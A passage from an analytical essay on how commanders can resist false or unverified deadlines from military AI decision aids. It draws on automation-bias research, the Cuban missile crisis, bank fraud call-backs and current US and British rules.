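The simplest rule is that a human must sign. A signature establishes who is responsible for the strike, but the colonel can sign without knowing how old the image is or whether the aircraft could leave the base. The rule is more useful if she expects to have to explain her decision. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people followed faulty automated advice less often when they knew they would have to account for the accuracy of their decisions.

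Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, similarly proposes in *The Triage Trap* that whoever authorises a strike should state in one sentence why this target meets the criteria at this moment. If they can't put it plainly, the authorisation should wait. The colonel's honest sentence would be "the software expects them to fire at 3:00", which would at least show her how little evidence she has. Talbert admits that such statements can become a ritual. A staff that has to write forty a night will soon reuse the same wording.

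General warnings about automation bias are also weak. In a small experiment published by Jennifer Bahner and colleagues in 2008, 24 people ran a simulated control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Everyone heard that the aid could be wrong, but only some saw it fail during training. Those who had seen it fail checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

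A fixed pause doesn't by itself give the colonel any new information. If the rules made her wait five minutes and nothing arrived, she would have six minutes left and the same image. Extra time doesn't reliably make people more sceptical either. In the study by Cao and others, people with less time to reconsider usually relied on the AI less. If developers tuned the software on approvals, it could also end up setting deadlines long enough for the pause but too short for a real check.

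### What happens if nobody answers

Every deadline has a default on expiry, which is what happens if nobody decides in time. If the colonel's headquarters treats silence as consent, the missiles will launch even if her phone is dead or she is still questioning the analyst. If silence means no strike, a short deadline can still pressure her, but the missiles won't launch without her approval.

Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies in 2019 and found that people chose an option considerably more often when it was the default. The studies covered choices such as consumer purchases and organ donation, so they are only a rough guide to decisions in a command post.

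A closer military precedent is the procedure the US Strategic Air Command adopted in the late 1950s for sending its bombers towards the Soviet Union on a warning. The crews flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue, so the bombers would have come home if the radio had failed after a false alarm. They would also have turned back if a real attack had destroyed the command posts before they could send the order.

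A government that fears such an attack has a reason to want a different default. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union began operating a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, it allowed a crew in a deep bunker to launch the remaining missiles if sensors had detected nuclear explosions and the crew had lost contact with the leadership. Even under those conditions, a launch apparently still required the crew to act.

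Defence against incoming missiles is the usual exception, because there may be only seconds to respond. The Pentagon's autonomy directive exempts some supervised defensive weapons from its senior review if they protect bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and target objects rather than people. But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, after their computers classified both aircraft as missiles. Talbert writes that the crews trusted these classifications over contradictory human observations. An exception for missile defence therefore puts aircraft at risk when the software cannot distinguish them from missiles.

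The expected loss from the no-strike default depends on how often the threats are real. With the illustrative losses used earlier, 100 for a mistaken strike and 200 for an unanswered attack, not striking is better if the chance of a real threat is below one in three. If the headquarters also orders aircraft off the base whenever a deadline expires, and this halves the damage from an attack, not striking is better up to a chance of one in two. At the 60% used in the earlier example, a strike that was sure to arrive in time would still have the lower expected loss, 40 against 60, so a headquarters that adopts the default should expect to lose more in such cases than it would by striking.

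### Kennedy's quarantine of Cuba, 1962

The best-known attempt to gain time with a reversible step came in October 1962. An American spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and on 20 October President Kennedy's advisers met to decide what to do. According to JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), intelligence officers told them that 16 missiles were operational and could be fired about 18 hours after an order.

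General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported that the chiefs wanted an air strike on Tuesday. He argued mainly that this was the "last chance" to destroy the missiles, because the Soviets would soon camouflage them so well that nobody could find them. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, returned to the same point. Theodore Sorensen disagreed with both. He said the buildup would end if a naval blockade held, and everyone seemed to agree that the Soviets would not use force to break one.

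The opportunity that Taylor thought was about to disappear was more limited than it sounded. Defense Secretary McNamara said that an air strike would destroy at most two-thirds of the missiles and that the Soviets could fire the rest. By waiting, the president would therefore give up a partial solution that McNamara thought would probably lead to an invasion.

Kennedy agreed that the threat grew worse every day and noted an estimate that about 50 missiles would be operational by mid-December. But he chose the blockade, which the administration called a quarantine, and ordered that an air strike on the missile sites be ready in three days. If the blockade began on Sunday, he said, he would know by Monday or Tuesday whether work on the missiles had stopped. He could still strike later, although it might be harder.

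The next day, Kennedy told Taylor to take the steps that would shorten the time between a decision to invade and the first landings. The State Department's *Minutes of the 506th Meeting of the National Security Council* record that the existing plan put an invasion seven days after the first air strike. The decision window is what remains after subtracting response time, so a faster response leaves more time to decide. But McNamara warned that saving this time would require some irreversible steps at once, so preparations that allow a longer wait can themselves commit a government. Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy, also wanted a 24-hour grace period so that Moscow could send its ships new instructions before the Navy stopped any of them.

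Kennedy may not have been resisting pressure at that meeting. According to History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 4)*, he told the Joint Chiefs on 19 October that he had decided to begin with a blockade, and did not consult them about it. If so, he had made up his mind after several days of private discussion. He had those days partly because the Soviets did not know what the photographs showed, an advantage the colonel lacks.

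On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to withdraw missiles from Turkey. American aircraft had kept photographing the launch sites throughout the crisis, so Taylor's deadline seems to have been too early. The delay helped mainly by giving Khrushchev time to back down. American officials still did not know the most dangerous facts. McNamara had estimated that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba, and the CIA's director did not know whether any nuclear warheads had arrived. There were about 40,000 Soviet troops, and warheads were already on the island, some of them for short-range weapons that could have hit an invasion force.

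The quarantine was also more dangerous than the word "reversible" suggests. More missiles became operational during that week. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane and killed its pilot. The same day, American warship crews dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Historians disagree about how close the submarine's captain came to firing the torpedo.

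### Giving a president more time

Chambers and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government, also examined ways to give a president more time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They consider more time useful only if it leads to better decisions. Much of their advice is about what officials should do before any alarm.

Even perfect sensors would add only seconds or minutes of warning, because a missile's flight time limits how early it can be detected. Earlier signs of an attack, such as unusual movements of an enemy's nuclear forces, could give officials more time. These signs are ambiguous, but Chambers and colleagues think false positives would do limited harm because officials would respond with planning and discussion rather than a launch. The colonel could likewise act on one doubtful image if the action was to wake an analyst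 or warn the air base.

Chambers and colleagues also propose a handbook for nuclear crises with each nuclear-armed adversary, listing likely decision points and the information each decision would need. Advisers would practise at least once a year. If the president had no time to attend, a former elected official or a close confidant could play the part. They judge that better procedures and better-prepared advisers would bring the most benefit for the least money, but offer no measurements to support this. They also see a risk that a busy official who attends a single exercise will rely too heavily on it in a real crisis.

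Some of this work had begun by 2019. Staff had rewritten the scripts for emergency conferences with the president to make them more conversational and less like an interrogation. The study recommends that no procedure should push a president towards a decision, as the system General Butler had described was built to do.

Another proposal is a display that would help a president grasp the situation faster. It could save minutes, but it would also be a decision aid. If it took its timings from a misaligned system, the president would face the same problem as the colonel.

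Chambers and colleagues also recommend forces that could survive an attack. A mobile land-based missile would improve survival most, but it would be expensive and politically unpopular. They reject the more drastic option of taking missiles off alert so that nobody could launch them quickly. In a crisis, they argue, each side would rush to restore its readiness, and crews that rarely practised would make more mistakes. This is a serious objection to removing quick options altogether, but a weaker one to a rule about who may claim that time is short, since that rule would leave the missiles on alert.

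### Who sets the deadline

In the colonel's headquarters, one program proposes the strike, estimates the time left and so influences how much review the strike will get. A commander could give these jobs to different people. A watch officer could keep a table of measured times for sending an order and preparing the missiles. An intelligence analyst could use evidence the software had not processed to estimate a range of times when the enemy might fire. The review procedure would then depend on the action. A strike across a border would always need a second officer's agreement, and a claim that less than half an hour remained would bring more people into the discussion.

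Armed forces already separate some of these jobs. Talbert notes that in US dynamic targeting, the analyst who finds a target is rarely the commander who authorises the strike. But the software's estimate of how much time is left may still be the only one.

Talbert also suggests hiding an AI's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgment. A headquarters could hide the countdown in the same way. One officer would assess the image without knowing the claimed deadline while another watched the clock. The experiment with alien patients gives this some indirect support, because people under time pressure followed the flawed advice less if they had given their own answer first. But they could all see the timers, and nobody has tested hiding the deadline.

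Talbert is more concerned that software may leave out options before a commander sees anything. He thinks doctrine should require the software to show rival explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty in specified cases, even if this takes longer. He also wants questioning a target to be as easy as approving it. If questioning takes five clicks and approving takes one, approval will become the default whatever the written rules require.

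All of this takes people and time. A two-minute call to a second officer would use almost a fifth of the colonel's window, and a small unit may have no second officer awake. The separation is also only nominal if the watch officer copies 3:00 from the same screen, because the headquarters still has only one estimate.

### Dissent and devil's advocates

In several of the historical cases, somebody had doubts that never reached the leader. After Chilcot's inquiry into the Iraq war, Britain's defence ministry tried to make disagreement part of normal work. According to an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Defence*, it introduced a "Guide to Reasonable Challenge" across the department and taught officials, including at the Defence Academy, how to challenge decisions. The Ministry of Defence's *The good operation* (2018), a handbook for people who plan military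 operations, combined the guide with a checklist based on Chilcot's findings.

Written encouragement to object is not always enough. A later review of the Ajax armoured vehicle, which had injured soldiers with noise and vibration during trials, found a "marked failure" by officials to escalate their concerns (Civil Service World, *MoD creates more routes for officials to raise safety concerns following review*). Chilcot told MPs in 2016 that senior officials should "take their courage in both hands" and challenge ministers (Foster 2016, *Iraq inquiry chair Sir John Chilcot calls on senior civil servants*). Many people won't object if it takes that much courage. A headquarters could make objecting easier by recording every objection, giving the objector a direct line to the next commander, and barring superiors from punishing an honest objection that turns out to be wrong.

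Another approach is to appoint someone to argue against each proposal. Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments in 1990 and found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate's critique than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared appointed critics with people who really disagreed. Real dissent led to more original thinking, while a devil's advocate sometimes led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

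Something like this happened over Vietnam. George Ball, a senior State Department official, opposed escalating the war, and his colleagues came to treat him as the official devil's advocate. James Thomson, who had worked in the White House, wrote in 1968 that this arrangement left everyone comfortable, because Ball had made his case and the others had heard him out. The policy stayed the same. Ball's doubts were real, but once voicing them became his job, his colleagues could predict them and so discount them.

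After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against the prevailing assessment. Israel was surprised again on 7 October 2023, but one failure in fifty years does not prove the unit useless, because nobody can count the mistakes it prevented.

Eleven minutes is too short for a debate, but it may be long enough for a limited right to object. The colonel's intelligence analyst could be allowed to hold any strike once, for four minutes, if he names the evidence he is waiting for. Having to name the evidence would prevent some empty objections, and the time limit would stop one nervous officer from blocking a response altogether. The hold would fail if the analyst never dared to use it, and it would be dangerous if only four minutes remained.

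### How banks handle urgent payments

Companies face invented deadlines every day. A criminal poses as a director or supplier and demands a large transfer before the end of the afternoon. The standard defence is a call-back, in which the employee phones the supposed sender on a number already on file. The employee doesn't need to judge whether the message or the deadline is plausible.

The rule fails if the criminal controls the channel used for the check. In 2024 an employee of Arup, an engineering firm, sent about $25 million to fraudsters in Hong Kong. He had suspected the email that asked for the money until he joined a video call with what looked like the finance director and other colleagues, all of them faked. The colonel would make the same mistake if she asked the software to confirm its own deadline, or telephoned a headquarters that was looking at the same screen.

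Since 30 October 2024, British banks have also been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. They must tell the customer and cover any interest or charges the delay causes. Most customers never notice the rule because it applies only to suspicious payments, but a delay could still make a home buyer miss the completion date.

The evidence of an effect is disappointing, mainly because there is so little of it. British losses to scams in which victims send the money themselves fell by about 2% in 2024, but the new power was in force for only the last two months of the year. Three weeks before it began, Britain had also started requiring banks to reimburse most victims, which gave them another reason to stop suspicious payments. No published trial appears to have isolated the effect of either delays or call-backs.

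A headquarters could adopt the call-back more easily than the long delay. The call takes a minute or two, and the staff can prepare the list of numbers in advance. A 72-hour hold makes sense for a bank, which can compensate a customer for a late payment, but no compensation would make up for a late response at an air base.

### Practising with false deadlines

Bahner's experiment suggests that officers would check more if they had seen the software fail. Exercises could therefore include deadlines that the instructors know are false. These would have to appear fairly often, because people are bad at noticing rare problems. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

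The exercises would also need many real deadlines, with penalties for officers who ignored them. Otherwise an officer could get a perfect score by refusing every strike. The West Point cadets often rejected correct advice, so excessive doubt is a realistic risk. Instructors should also keep the test data off live screens, because test data appeared on NORAD's live screens in 1979.

Experience with fake phishing emails suggests that exercises may bring only modest improvement. UC San Diego Health sent simulated attacks to about 19,500 employees over eight months, and researchers tracked the results. Employees who received training after clicking on a bad link were only about 2% less likely to fall for later ones. Officers in an exercise would probably pay more attention than hospital staff checking email, but they might also learn to recognise an exercise and behave differently during ordinary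 duty.

Heavy workloads also cause haste, so a command can limit how many targets each officer approves. American rules limit people who examine cervical smears for cancer to 100 slides in 24 hours, a response to reports in the 1980s that overworked laboratories were missing tumours. If a proper review of a target takes 20 minutes, an officer can complete 24 in an eight-hour shift, and a command that handled a thousand targets a day would need about 42 such shifts.

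That would be expensive, and in war the pressure is to approve more targets. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* cites a former senior military official who said that after about two weeks of any conflict, staffs have worked through their target lists and commanders demand more. Under this pressure, a staff might count ten buildings as one target to stay within the limit. A limit also would not help the colonel, whose false alarm could be the only alarm that night.

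CSET recommends that people who use decision aids in lethal operations pass an exam to earn an official qualification, and that their units be certified regularly. It also recommends that commanders specify when and where their staffs may use the software, and that units have an officer who records the software's faults and the users' mistakes. The exam could test CSET's distinction between predictions that rest on physical laws and predictions about people, for which accurate models don't exist. Given the eleven-minute figure, a qualified officer should be able to explain that the missiles' flight time follows from physical laws, while the 3:00 attack is a guess about what an enemy commander will do.

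A certificate can go out of date as soon as developers update the software. CSET's continuous cycle is meant to deal with this, though it takes officers away from other work. Nobody seems to have measured whether certification makes officers better at resisting a false deadline.

### The argument that delay loses battles

The strongest objection to these practices is that some deadlines are real. Talbert, who wants more friction, accepts that against a comparable enemy "slow can be dead". In a paper on the lessons of the Iraq inquiry, published by UK Parliament, the British government warned that the consequences of doing nothing can match or exceed the risks of acting.

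Israel faced this choice on the morning of 6 October 1973, when its leaders had a credible warning that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff, David Elazar, asked for a preemptive air strike. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, mainly because she expected to need American help and feared losing it if Israel seemed to have started the war. She approved a large call-up of reserves instead. The warning was true, and the attack came at two in the afternoon, when the Israelis had expected it at about six. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war. Historians disagree about how much an air strike would have achieved, and the United States did send weapons, so Meir's decision may still have been right.

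Commanders can sort decisions by whether anyone can undo the action and by how much harm waiting could do, because a single rule for every decision would be a mistake.

| | Waiting costs little | Waiting could cost a great deal |
|---|---|---|
| **People can undo the action** | Use normal judgment and review it later, for example when sending a drone to look at the launchers | Act at once on the software's word, for example by moving aircraft off the base |
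| **Nobody can undo the action** | Finish every check, for example before bombing a depot that will still be there tomorrow | Take reversible steps at once, and strike only on evidence from outside the software or once an attack has begun |

The colonel's strike belongs in the bottom right-hand corner, where every rule has a drawback. If the brigade does fire at 3:00 and no outside evidence arrives by 2:21, under this rule she will lose whatever she could not move off the base. Her superiors would accept that loss in exchange for fewer strikes on forces that were not about to attack. That trade looks good if most urgent alerts are false, as in the illustrative headquarters where 8% were true, and poor if most are real.

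Commanders have to do this sorting before an alert, according to the type of action. If the staff does it during one, the software's deadline will determine how harmful waiting seems, so a false deadline will determine which procedure the staff applies to it. An enemy who learns the rules might plan around them, for example by preparing every attack so that it leaves little outside evidence. A staff can keep some of the details secret, but people who have to follow a rule in eleven minutes need to have practised it.

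Whether an action is reversible also depends on how the enemy interprets it. Russia could have sent its reservists home in 1914, but Germany treated their mobilisation as a reason for war. Aircraft evacuating a base could appear to be preparing an attack if they fly towards the border, so the evacuation plan should send them away from it.

Technology can sometimes make a strike easier to reverse. Newer versions of the US Tomahawk cruise missile can accept a new target in flight. Suppose the colonel's missiles could do the same. If she gave the order at 2:21, they would launch at 2:35 and arrive at 3:00. The satellite passes at 2:50, so if the image reached her within a few minutes and showed that the launchers were empty, she could divert the missiles before they hit. A stricter procedure, like the old one for bombers, would send the missiles into open ground unless she gave a second order.

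This would be an improvement, but she would still be taking a risk. The enemy might see the missiles coming and fire everything it had, or the radio link might fail. Knowing she could change her mind later would also make it easier to say yes at 2:21.

### What current rules require

Most of these practices have some precedent in existing rules, but few of those rules cover who controls a deadline. The table compares the practices with the closest requirements in public documents, mostly American.

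| Practice | Closest existing requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Silence means no strike | Somebody with authority must order the strike, and the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's law of war manual tells attackers to presume that people are civilians unless information indicates otherwise | What happens when software reports that time is running out |
| Reversible steps first | Commanders must take feasible precautions to protect civilians | Whether software must show options other than a strike |
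| Separate control of the deadline | Different people usually find a target and approve the strike | Who estimates the time left |
| Protected dissent | Officers must refuse clearly illegal orders, and British guidance encourages challenge | Orders that are legal but hasty |
| Call-back on a separate channel | A missile warning must have confirmation from two kinds of sensor | Urgent claims about conventional targets |
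| Exercises, limits and certification | The autonomy directive requires training for people who operate autonomous weapons | Decision aids and the number of approvals per officer |

Britain has gone further on one of CSET's proposals. A 2024 defence ministry directive requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. In the United States, Defense One found in March 2026 "scant evidence" that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep users of its AI tools sharp, or even monitoring how the tools affect them. Published accounts of the April 2026 targeting doctrine mention no rule about deadlines.

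Any of these practices would probably need an exception for emergencies, like the waiver for "urgent military need" in the autonomy directive. But if the exception let a commander skip the second officer whenever less than fifteen minutes remained, the software could remove the safeguard by reporting eleven. The exception should instead depend on something the software doesn't control, such as a radar track of a missile already in flight.
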